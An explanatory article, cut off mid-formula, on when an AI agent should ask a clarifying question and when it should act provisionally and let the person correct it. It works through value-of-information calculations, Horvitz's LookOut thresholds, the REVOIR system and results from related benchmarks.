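# Clarifying an Unclear Request First or Acting Provisionally and Correcting Later

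## Two ways to handle an unclear request

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a person or organisation through a series of actions, such as searching files, querying a database or writing a document. People's requests often leave out something the agent needs to know. The agent can ask what the person meant before it starts, or it can take a first step on its best guess, show the result and let the person react. A wrong guess at the start of a long job can spoil everything built on it, but an agent that asks about every detail saves its user very little work.

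*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to produce a quarterly report without being told whether to use calendar or fiscal quarters. The first calendar quarter runs from January to March. If the company's financial year begins in February, its first fiscal quarter runs from February to April, and every quarterly total is different. The agent takes 30 actions on the wrong table before the mistake is discovered, and one question at step two would have avoided that work.

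Suppose the request comes from a sales manager, and the agent asks first. It opens the sales database, finds that the financial year starts in February, and asks her whether she wants fiscal or calendar quarters. She replies "fiscal", and the agent builds the right table without having to redo it. Asking takes a short message each way plus the wait, which is a minute if she is at her desk and most of a day if she is on a long flight.

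Now suppose the agent acts first. It guesses that she means calendar quarters, and after three or four actions it sends her a rough table for one quarter, saved as a new file, with the months printed above the columns. She replies that the first quarter should start in February, so the agent regroups the data and carries on. If the guess had been right, she would have had no question to answer and the report would already be under way.

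The original example is a little unfair to this second strategy because the agent takes 30 actions without showing anyone its work. The version of acting first that deserves a defence includes showing the work along the way.

### The basic terms

The manager is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Her *intent* is what she wants from the request, and the agent knows only part of it. Developers increasingly expect agents to serve the intent as well as the wording. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

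A task is *underspecified* when its instructions leave out something the agent needs in order to do what the principal meant. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together don't determine which actions the user wants. Ambiguous wording alone therefore doesn't make a task underspecified, because the context may make the meaning clear. If last quarter's report is in the same folder, with columns running from February to April, the manager's request is probably clear enough.

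Gulati and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds, taken from an earlier set of test tasks called LHAW: the goal (what the finished product should be), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or the context (background knowledge of the field). They also separate gaps by consequence. Some make the task fail, some lead to valid work that the user did not want, and some do no harm. A report on the wrong quarters, for example, is valid but unwanted, which is a problem because nothing in the report looks wrong.

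An agent asks a *clarifying question* to find out which reading of the request the principal means. A *provisional action* is a step the agent takes on its best guess, in a form that the principal can inspect and the agent can undo or change. Making the rough table in its own file is a provisional action, but overwriting last year's report would not be. A *correction* is the principal's instruction to change work the agent has already done.

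Agents differ widely in how readily they ask questions. Gulati and colleagues ran three models through 100 sessions each of underspecified office tasks, with a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Newer models have since replaced these, and a low rate is not necessarily a fault, because some of the gaps were harmless. Still, such different rates on the same kind of task suggest that the models were not all following a sound rule about when to ask. Telling a model to ask more does not give it such a rule. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models often commit to one reading of an unclear query, and that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

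### Why the agent needs a belief

A word with two readings is an easy case, and most requests fit far more than two intents. The manager may want revenue or profit, one region or all of them, a table for herself or slides for the board. An agent that picks one interpretation and treats it as known cannot judge how risky the pick was or how useful a clarifying question would be. It needs a *belief* in the technical sense, which is a probability for each intent the principal might have, with the probabilities adding up to one.

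Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, update such a belief with Bayes' rule. Write θ for a possible intent and b(θ) for its probability. After each new message from the principal,

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(message | θ)

where the last term is the probability that a principal with intent θ would have sent that message, and the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they again add up to one.

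Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a manager wants calendar quarters and a 40% chance that the manager wants fiscal quarters. The manager then mentions that the report is for the auditors. If people who want fiscal quarters are three times as likely to say something like this as people who want calendar quarters, the weights become 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for fiscal and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for calendar, or 67% and 33%. The agent's best guess has changed from calendar to fiscal quarters before it has asked or done anything.

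The same formula applies to an answer to a question and a reaction to a draft. A manager who wanted calendar quarters would almost never answer "fiscal, please" or respond to a calendar-quarter draft with "why is January in the first quarter?" Either message therefore makes it almost certain that she wants fiscal quarters. The two strategies can be compared because both produce evidence about the same unknown intent, though at different times and with different amounts of effort.

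Nobody can list every intent a person might have, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a few candidates in plain words (five in their question-answering experiments) and score how well each one fits the conversation. If the true intent is not among them, reweighting them will not find it, but the model can propose new candidates as the conversation goes on.

### Where the problem comes from

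Researchers studied how to infer people's goals from their actions long before language models existed. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) set out a psychological theory in which people understand someone else's actions by inferring the actor's goal and organising the actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) called plan recognition the inverse of plan synthesis, since it works backwards from actions to a goal instead of looking for actions that reach a given goal.

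Requests became part of the subject early because people also speak with a goal in mind. Israel and Sidner (1981) pointed out in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers’ Plans* that a speaker may state only a goal and expect a response that meets it. For example, "The auditors are coming on Thursday" can be a request for a report.

In *goal recognition*, an observer infers a goal from behaviour. In most early work the observer only watched. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) objects that this assumes an observer who can watch continually without using time or other resources, and who has no other job. Its example is a home robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen, and reach the right door in time to open it for the person it helps. Checking where the person is heading can take time from the cleaning. The model gives the robot actions for doing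 its own work, for observing the person, and for committing to a final prediction of the person's goal. The best plan trades these off.

In *active goal recognition*, an observer trying to infer someone's goal may act to learn more, as well as watch. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) illustrates this with a police search. A suspect in the city centre plans to escape by plane, train or bus, and the police can block only one route. They send a drone to the zoo, which is on the best route to the airport but not on any best route to either station. If the drone spots the suspect there, the police can infer that the suspect is heading for the airport. This inference assumes that the suspect takes the best route, which Shvo and McIlraith acknowledge can be too strong an assumption.

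How much an observer learns depends on where it looks. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single monitor and two possible destinations. A monitor on a stretch shared by both routes will very likely go off but reveal almost nothing about the destination. A monitor on the way to just one destination is informative even when it doesn't go off, because the other destination then becomes more likely.

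Shvo and McIlraith warn that an observer that wants certainty about the suspect's destination could commandeer a helicopter and fly the suspect to the airport. They therefore want the observer to find out which goal the actor is pursuing without bringing that goal about. An assistant that acts on a guess can make a milder version of the same mistake. A manager who receives a finished calendar-quarter report ten minutes before her meeting will probably use it, even if she meant something else.

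The observer can also ask. Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Plan Recognition*, studied students in a virtual chemistry laboratory who had to find out which of four substances react. A student who mixes A with B may be starting to test every pair, or may be about to pour all four into one flask. Here, seven observed actions left more than 11,000 possible explanations on average. Asking a student to describe the whole plan takes time and invites errors, and asking whether one complete explanation is correct reveals almost nothing if the answer is no. Mirsky and colleagues therefore had the program ask about one part of an explanation at a time. Because many explanations share a part, a yes or a no can rule out many of them at once. The program needed the fewest questions when it chose each one by how much it should reduce the uncertainty. The researchers wanted to limit the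 number of questions because interrupting students can disrupt their learning.

Unlike the suspect in the drone example, who does not want the police to know the destination, the manager wants the agent to get her report right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore treat the exchange as a cooperative game, in which user and assistant share one measure of success but only the user knows the intent that determines it. They also allow the user to correct the assistant after it has acted, which they say earlier work on clarification over several turns had neglected. The assistant can then learn what the user wants by acting as well as by asking, and there are arguments for each strategy.

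### The argument for asking first

1. *The uncertainty affects what the agent would do.* Fiscal and calendar quarters give different tables. If the company's financial year began in January, the two readings would come to the same thing and the question would waste the manager's time.
2. *The principal can answer before seeing any work.* The manager knows which quarters she wants, and the question makes sense to her without a draft in front of her.
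3. *An answer costs less than reviewing and repairing a wrong attempt.* On one side she reads a line and writes a word. On the other she reads a table, spots the error and explains it, and the agent does the work again.

If all three hold, the agent should ask before it starts. Under the first premise, being unsure is not by itself a reason to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise the common method of asking until uncertainty falls below some threshold, because it ignores whether the answers improve the result. The third premise compares an answer with a *wrong* attempt, but a first guess may well be right. A full comparison has to account for how likely that is. Decision theorists do this by calculating the value of information, which is how much better the agent's later decisions should be because of what it learns.

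### The argument for acting first

4. *The agent can undo the step cheaply, effects on other people included.* It can delete a draft file. It cannot take a figure back from a colleague who has already quoted it to a customer.
5. *The principal will see the mistake and recognise it as one.* The manager has to open the table, and she has to notice that January is in the wrong place.
6. *The correction comes before much later work depends on the guess.* Regrouping one rough table takes a moment. By action 30 there may be charts, growth rates and a written summary that all rest on the same wrong quarters.

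If these three conditions hold, a wrong guess does little damage and a right one saves the principal a question, so the agent should start the work and show what it has done. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow that acting on the request directly may be best when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards.

The two arguments are compatible. If the manager is at her desk and the agent puts a rough table in a separate file, all six premises could be true, and the choice then depends on which message is less trouble for her. Small changes to the case can affect this choice. Premise 4 is false if the agent's first step is to email the figures to shareholders, and premise 2 is false if the manager has never thought about quarters and will only know what she wants when she sees it. The failure of one argument does not establish the other, because a principal may be unable to answer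 in advance when the step is also impossible to undo. Whether an agent should ask or act therefore depends on which of the six premises are true in its case.

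## Comparing the value of a question with the value of a first attempt

A question is worth asking when the answer will probably improve the agent's work by more than the trouble of asking. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits decision theorists of the 1960s with two ways to measure that improvement. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) measured the value of information as an increase in expected utility. Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), measured it as the most a person should pay to learn something before choosing.

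In one of the paper's examples, a department chooses between $0 for certain and a bet with equal chances of winning and losing $1,000. The bet is worth $0 on average. If the department could learn the outcome first, it would bet only when it was going to win, and would make $500 on average. For a department that cares only about its average return, the information is therefore worth $500 by either definition.

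### The value of a question

The same calculation works for an agent that is unsure what its principal wants. Write U(θ, a) for how good action a is if the intent is θ. An agent that acts now, on its present belief b, can expect at best

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

Now suppose it asks a question first. Each possible answer y has some probability P(y) and would change the belief from b to a new belief b_y, after which the agent would again pick the best action. The value of information of the question is the average result after the answer minus the result without it:

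VoI = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

If q is what the question costs the principal in time and attention, the agent should ask when VoI is greater than q.

In the example of the quarterly report, the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager wants calendar quarters and a 30% chance that she wants fiscal ones. The right table is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent acts now, it builds the calendar table, and the expected value is 0.7. If it asks "calendar or fiscal?", it will build the right table whatever she replies, and the expected value is 1. Asking therefore adds 0.3 to the expected value, so if the drawbacks of asking amount to 0.1, the agent should ask.

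Suppose the agent instead asks whether the report is for the manager's own team or for the board, and the two answers are equally likely. Boards are a little more likely to want fiscal quarters, so "the board" would lower the chance that she wants calendar quarters to 60%, and "my team" would raise it to 80%. The agent learns something from either answer, but it builds the calendar table in both cases, so its chance of being right still averages 70%. The question has no value, and the agent should not ask it because it takes up some of the manager's time.

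A free answer cannot make the expected result worse, because the agent can ignore it and act as it had planned. *Sequential Decisions* states as a basic theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better if that evidence might change the final decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that the agent benefits only if it changes its plan in response to the answer.

A fact can affect the outcome of a decision without changing which option is best. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a person holds facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent mixes ingredients to make candy. Today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so a question about that price has no value. A question about the price of maltose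 does have value, because that price changes the best recipe.

The benchmark also pairs useful facts with "twins" that sound just as important. In a task about planning rides, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first fact changes the best plan. To label the facts, Tang and colleagues had a program compute the most the safest plan could lose if the agent did not know whether a fact held. The value of information is an average rather than a worst case, but both measures are zero when one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

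The four language models tested were poor at telling which facts mattered to the plan. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed it and 32–41% of those that didn't. They had much less trouble with planning itself. When the first message included every fact, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask.

### Information gain

Many clarification methods choose questions by *expected information gain*, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

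H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log b(θ)

which is zero when the agent is certain and largest when every intent is equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. Utility doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of four equally likely colleagues will present the report, and the name won't appear in it. Asking about the presenter would remove 2 bits of uncertainty, while asking about the quarters would remove only 0.88 bits. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask who is presenting before asking which table to build, even though the presenter's name has no bearing on its work.

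Information gain is a sensible substitute for the value of information when each intent calls for a different action and all mistakes are equally bad. This is true of guessing games, and Grand and colleagues (2025) used information gain for an agent that plays Battleship. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two measures agree when an agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true intent and there is no penalty for sending messages. With that reward, knowing the intent is the task itself, whereas in most office work it is only a means to an end.

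### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied expected utility to LookOut, an assistant in Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule an appointment, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

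Consider first the choice between acting and doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, acting is better when

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted) > p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

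Each side is a straight line in p, and the lines cross at a threshold probability p*. Solving for it gives

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where the harm is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't want the service, and the benefit is how much better it is to act when the user does. An unwanted appointment window that does a lot of harm calls for a high threshold.

Asking adds a third line. Horvitz points out that asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the service, because a question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted action. It is usually worse than acting when the user does want it, because the question holds things up. The utilities might look like this:

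| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open an appointment | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Without the option to ask, LookOut should act when p is above 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. With that option, it should do nothing when p is below 30%, ask when p is between 30% and 85%, and act when p is above 85%. If questions annoy the user so much that asking is worth only 0.7, asking is never the best choice, and the single threshold of 67% applies again.

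The thresholds shift with the user's situation. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window does more harm, so the threshold for acting rises. When the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also designed LookOut to limit the harm from wrong guesses. It showed the appointment to the user for editing before saving it. If it could not identify a day and time in the message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, so even an imprecise guess brought the user close to the right date. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. These features raise the utility of acting wrongly, which lowers the threshold for acting.

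Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend the thresholds to any number of actions, provided that each action's utility is linear in p and the actions have a suitable order. They warn that a fixed threshold on p alone isn't generally optimal, since two actions that are equally likely to be wanted can differ greatly in quality or risk. They also mention that a request for permission can be valuable even if it reveals nothing about the principal's intent. For example, asking "May I overwrite last year's report?" can change what the agent is allowed to do.

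### Stakes and the cost of a question

LookOut needed one probability and a few utilities. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the general formula to language models, which estimate the belief and simulate the principal's possible answers. At each turn, the agent estimates the value of several candidate questions, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the best one if the result is positive. Otherwise, it commits to a final action.

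Dong and colleagues tested whether the agent would respond to the stakes by using two versions of Twenty Questions. The agent had to guess an animal out of 100 for a reward of 1 in the first version, and pick the right diagnosis out of 15 for a reward of 10 in the second. They compared this agent with one that kept asking until it was 90% confident.

In one diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the confidence-based agent would have stopped after the ninth question with the wrong disease. The agent using value of information estimated that a further question was still worth 0.70, so it continued to the thirteenth and changed its answer to constipation. In the animal game, the agent using value of information stopped at about the eighth question, when it was 55% confident and had the right animal, while the confidence-based agent would have continued until the seventeenth. No single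 confidence threshold would make an agent continue in the first case and stop early in the second, because confidence doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be.

Across three sets of tasks and several penalties for asking questions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives were tuned after the results were known. It failed when the penalty was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the mixed game, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. It apparently overestimated how much its questions would help, which would fit the finding that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

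In these experiments, the exchange ends once the agent commits to an action. This is reasonable for a diagnosis that leads straight to treatment, but it leaves out the main advantage of acting first, which is that the principal can object.

### Adding the chance of a correction

A comparison that includes corrections needs a few more quantities. Let

- p be the chance that the agent's guess is right,
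- q the cost of a question,
- m the extra reviewing that the principal has to do if the agent acts first,
- D the chance that the principal notices a mistake,
- r the cost of redoing the work after a correction,
- L the loss from a mistake that nobody corrects.

Assume for now that an answer settles the matter. Asking then costs q and nothing else. Acting first always costs m. With probability 1 − p the guess is also wrong, which costs r if the principal notices and L if she doesn't. Acting first is therefore better when

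m + (1 − p) × [D × r + (1 − D) × L] < q

In the manager example, p = 0.7 and q = 0.1. Suppose she was going to read the table anyway, so m = 0, and that redoing it is a loss of 0.2 and an uncorrected mistake is a loss of 1. If she is certain to notice the wrong quarters, the expected loss from acting first is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This is less than the loss of 0.1 from asking, so the agent should act. If she would notice four times out of five, the expected loss from acting first is 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.108, so the agent should ask.

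| Chance that she notices a mistake (D) | Expected cost of acting first | How sure the agent must be to act first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.060 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.084 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.108 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.180 | 83% |
| 0% | 0.300 | 90% |

In the bottom row, the first action is final. The expected loss there is 0.3, the same as the question's value of information at the start of this section. The question is worth less when mistakes can be corrected, because some of the mistakes it would have prevented will be fixed anyway. If every mistake is sure to be noticed, the question is worth only 0.06.

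The last column corresponds to Horvitz's threshold between asking and acting. It ranges from 50% to 90% depending only on how reliably the principal notices mistakes, while the task and the annoyance of questions stay the same. It therefore matters a great deal how often people actually notice an agent's mistakes.

The other quantities can also change the decision. If reading a table that the manager would not otherwise have looked at counts as a loss of 0.05, the total loss from acting first is 0.11 even when D is 100%, and the agent should ask. If an uncorrected mistake counts as a loss of 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the report goes to regulators, the manager has to notice nearly 99% of mistakes for acting first to be better.

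The assumption that an answer resolves the ambiguity favours asking. Suppose there is only an 80% chance that the manager can say which quarters she wants before she sees them. If she can't, the agent has lost 0.1 by asking and must still act on its guess. In the row where D is 80%, asking now reduces the average loss by only 0.8 × 0.108 = 0.086, which is less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the agent should show her a table without asking first.

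### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR ("Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning"), a system that makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language. In their question-answering experiments, it takes the following steps at each turn.

1. A language model proposes and rates candidate intents, and REVOIR turns the ratings into weights that add up to one.
2. The model drafts an answer based on those weights and scores it against each intent. The weighted average is what REVOIR expects to achieve by acting now.
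3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each intent it plays the user and writes the reply that someone with that intent would give.
4. REVOIR updates the weights after each imagined reply, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average score, minus the cost of the two messages, is the value of asking.
5. If the user is able to correct the answer, the model imagines those corrections too, and REVOIR works out how good its second attempt would be.
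6. REVOIR asks its best question if that has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

With w for the largest weight, the value of acting in step 5 is

value of acting = expected score now + (1 − w) × (expected score after a correction − cost of the correction)

When the agent's action ends the exchange, only the first term remains. For the manager's request, suppose that correcting the agent and redoing the table together reduce the value by 0.2. If the first table is final, acting is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If she can correct the table, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, so REVOIR acts.

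Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use 1 − w as the chance that the user will send a correction. If the weights are accurate, it is also the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, so REVOIR in effect assumes that users will notice every mistake (the top row of the table above). That approximation is reasonable when someone asks about one film and gets an answer about another, but risky when a manager gets a plausible-looking table of the wrong quarters.

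### What REVOIR did in experiments

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of several television versions. A language model, given the intended meaning, played the user and answered the agent's questions. In one variant the agent's answer was final, while in the other the user could reject it and send a one-sentence correction, up to five times. The same model, with separate instructions, scored the last answer from 0 to 1.

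Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several other methods. REIGN is REVOIR with information gain in place of task reward. Entropy thresholding keeps asking until the agent's uncertainty is low enough. ReAct lets a language model reason in words about whether to ask. The word budgets set how long messages can be before REVOIR and REIGN penalize them. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the average number of clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, was as follows.

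| Method | Clarifications, answer final | Clarifications, user can correct | Score, answer final | Score, user can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 2.24 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 3.85 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.06 | 10.21 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.86 | 11.86 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 5.09 | 0.541 | 0.568 |

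Only REVOIR reduced its combined number of questions and corrections when corrections became available, and it did so at six of the seven word budgets, all but the smallest. At the smallest budget, it already asked fewer than two questions, and the corrections it received outnumbered the questions it saved. At the largest, it went from 5.57 questions to 2.58 questions and 1.27 corrections, and its answers improved slightly.

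The ReAct agent was told that it could commit to an answer sooner because the user would correct wrong ones. It still asked more questions than before, 4.45 instead of 3.80. Telling the agent about corrections was not enough for it to make good use of them, at least with this small model.

REVOIR mostly saved effort. An agent that answered at once scored 0.495, and one that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. When users could send corrections, ReAct's answers were as good as REVOIR's, but ReAct needed more clarifications.

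Results with other models were less uniform. Under every method except REIGN, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions once it expected corrections, so REVOIR was not the only method to adapt with that model. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and its answers did not consistently improve.

With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat all the methods that asked questions, because the model tended to answer several readings at once. For the Santa question, it listed four productions and their actors. It also helped that the scoring did not penalize length. Answering several readings is a good third option for short factual questions, since the user only has to read a few extra lines. It is less attractive for long tasks, where covering two readings can mean doing most of the work twice.

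The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent has to make breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Its score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, and the user could not correct the result.

With example user profiles to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples and 56.0% for new users, asking roughly two questions per meal. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44.1% and 42.9% while asking nearly ten. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% for the first group, about the same as an agent that always asked and used 22 questions.

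The value-of-information rule doesn't fully explain this result, because a good rule for choosing questions doesn't help much if the agent has a poor model of what the person might want. In the successful version, REVOIR tracked the probability of each preference separately. When it tracked whole sets of preferences instead, and had no examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as ReAct with a similar number of questions.

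### Limits of the comparison

REVOIR values a question as if action will follow immediately after the answer, so it can undervalue two questions that are useful only together.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the manager wants fiscal quarters and, independently, a 40% chance that the company has moved the start of its financial year from January to February. The agent needs the February table only if both are true, which has a probability of 16%. If it learns only that one of them is true, the January table is still the better bet, at 60%. Neither question is worth anything on its own, because the answer wouldn't change which table the agent chooses, but the two together are worth 0.16. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, asking both is well worthwhile, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will ask neither.

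In the Ask2Decide ride-planning task, for example, Tang and colleagues found that a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records. Once the agent knew the other missing facts, not knowing the limit could reduce the plan's value by 14%. The early return of vehicle 1, by contrast, mattered a lot at first but hardly at all once the agent knew the rest.

Simulated users are another weakness, because they tend to be more helpful than people. In the CondAmbigQA experiment, the simulated user was told to write a correction that pointed the agent towards the intended meaning. In Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user over 79 sessions. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. After such a reply the agent has to ask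 anyway or guess again, so acting first takes longer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judgement. Annotators who knew the intended meaning read finished conversations and decided whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but the simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 answers they rejected. The researchers also tested a user who declined to answer a fifth of the clarification requests, giving replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, although its internal model of the user did not allow for such replies.

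Finally, REVOIR does not fully support alternating between questions and partial actions. In the kitchen, it cannot open the fridge, find only oat milk, and then decide whether the question about milk is still worth asking. In both experiments, each action was a complete attempt, either an answer to the user's question or an entire breakfast. An agent working on a quarterly report can also do a small part of the job, and what it finds or how the manager reacts may resolve the question with less effort than asking or finishing the report.

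## What a partial action can reveal about the principal's wishes

The argument for asking first depends on the principal being able to answer before seeing any work (premise 2). A manager who has used fiscal quarters for years can say so, but she may not know whether she wants the regions side by side or one below the other until she sees one layout and finds it hard to read.

There are two possible reasons for this. She may have a stable preference that she can't describe, as most people can recognise a comfortable chair without knowing its dimensions. Or she may have no preference yet and form one while she compares pages. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, cite research in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct some of their preferences as they make a decision. They add that people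 find it hard to judge how much they value things, especially in exact numbers, so the paper's method only has users compare options.

An agent that updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule treats a reply as evidence about an intent that already exists, but the principal may not have formed one. If a manager has never thought about a page's layout and answers "side by side, I suppose", the agent becomes more confident about something she hasn't decided. Her reaction to an actual page is better evidence, because she is judging the thing she will have to use.

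### Options that double as questions

Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, have long faced this problem. One solution is a form where the buyer enters a maximum price, size and weight. An *example-critiquing* system instead shows a few products and lets the buyer react, for instance with "like this one, but lighter". The buyer may not have thought about weight before seeing a heavy laptop.

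The buyer may also buy one of the products, so each screen is both a recommendation and a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under very general assumptions the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Under those assumptions, asking the best question about what the buyer wants doesn't require showing a worse set of recommendations.

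Take a set S of k options, and suppose for now that the person always picks the best one for their intent. The set's value as a recommendation is the average value of that pick:

Σ b(θ) × max over x in S of U(θ, x)

Its value as a question is the average result when the system sees the pick, updates its belief to b_x, and then chooses the best of *all* the options it could offer:

Σ P(x is picked) × V(b_x)

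The second value can never be lower than the first, because the system can always just supply the option that was picked.

Suppose an agent may show the manager two of three tables, with these values:

| | She wants calendar quarters (60%) | She wants fiscal quarters (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calendar table | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Calendar table with a chart | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Plain fiscal table | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |

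The two tables with the highest averages are both calendar tables. She would pick the plain one whatever her intent, so her choice reveals nothing about that intent and the pair is worth only 0.64. Pairing the plain calendar table with the fiscal table is worth 1, both as a recommendation and as a question.

A pair of options can be a good question but a slightly worse recommendation. Offering the calendar table with a chart alongside the fiscal table is also worth 1 as a question, because her choice reveals which quarters she wants and the agent can then give her the right plain table. As a recommendation, the pair is worth only 0.94, because she might have to settle for the table with the chart.

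The proof uses the same idea. It starts with any set and replaces each option with whatever the system would supply if the person picked it. Here the chart version becomes the plain calendar table. The new set is at least as valuable as a recommendation as the old set was as a question, because the person can now see the system's eventual answer on the screen and pick it directly. So no question of this kind can be worth more than the best recommendation set.

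The result applies only when looking one question ahead, and only to questions of the form "which of these k options do you prefer?" An open question such as "what is this report for?" could be more useful. People also make mistakes when they choose. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the result still holds for sets of at most k options if every option other than the best has the same small chance of being picked. If mistakes are more likely between options of similar value, the best recommendation set is still nearly the best question.

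They also show that, without such mistakes, a question about imaginary products is never worth more than the best question about real ones. A system can therefore do without questions about imaginary products, which decision researchers often criticise. Their summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), mentions another practical advantage: the system doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending, and the user can decide when to stop.

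A shop already has its products, but an agent has to make each table it shows, and the theorem does not account for that effort. The theorem therefore applies best when options are easy to produce, as with two sample pages, and less well when the agent would have to write two complete reports.

The options also tell the person something about the agent. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it shows one low path that ends with the dishes stacked and one high path that doesn't, the person will think it is still confused about stacking. Robots that chose questions both to gain information and to make clear what they already knew learned as quickly as robots that considered information alone. An agent that is unsure only about quarters should therefore send two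 tables that differ only in their quarters.

### Learning from small improvements

One option can be enough if the principal is willing to change it. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies a system and a user who work together over many rounds. In round t, the system receives a request x_t and presents a result y_t, such as a ranked list of web pages. The user returns a somewhat better version, ȳ_t, but never has to produce the best possible result, y*_t, or score anything.

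The theory measures how much the user's version helps:

U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) ≥ α × [U(y*_t) − U(y_t)] − ξ_t

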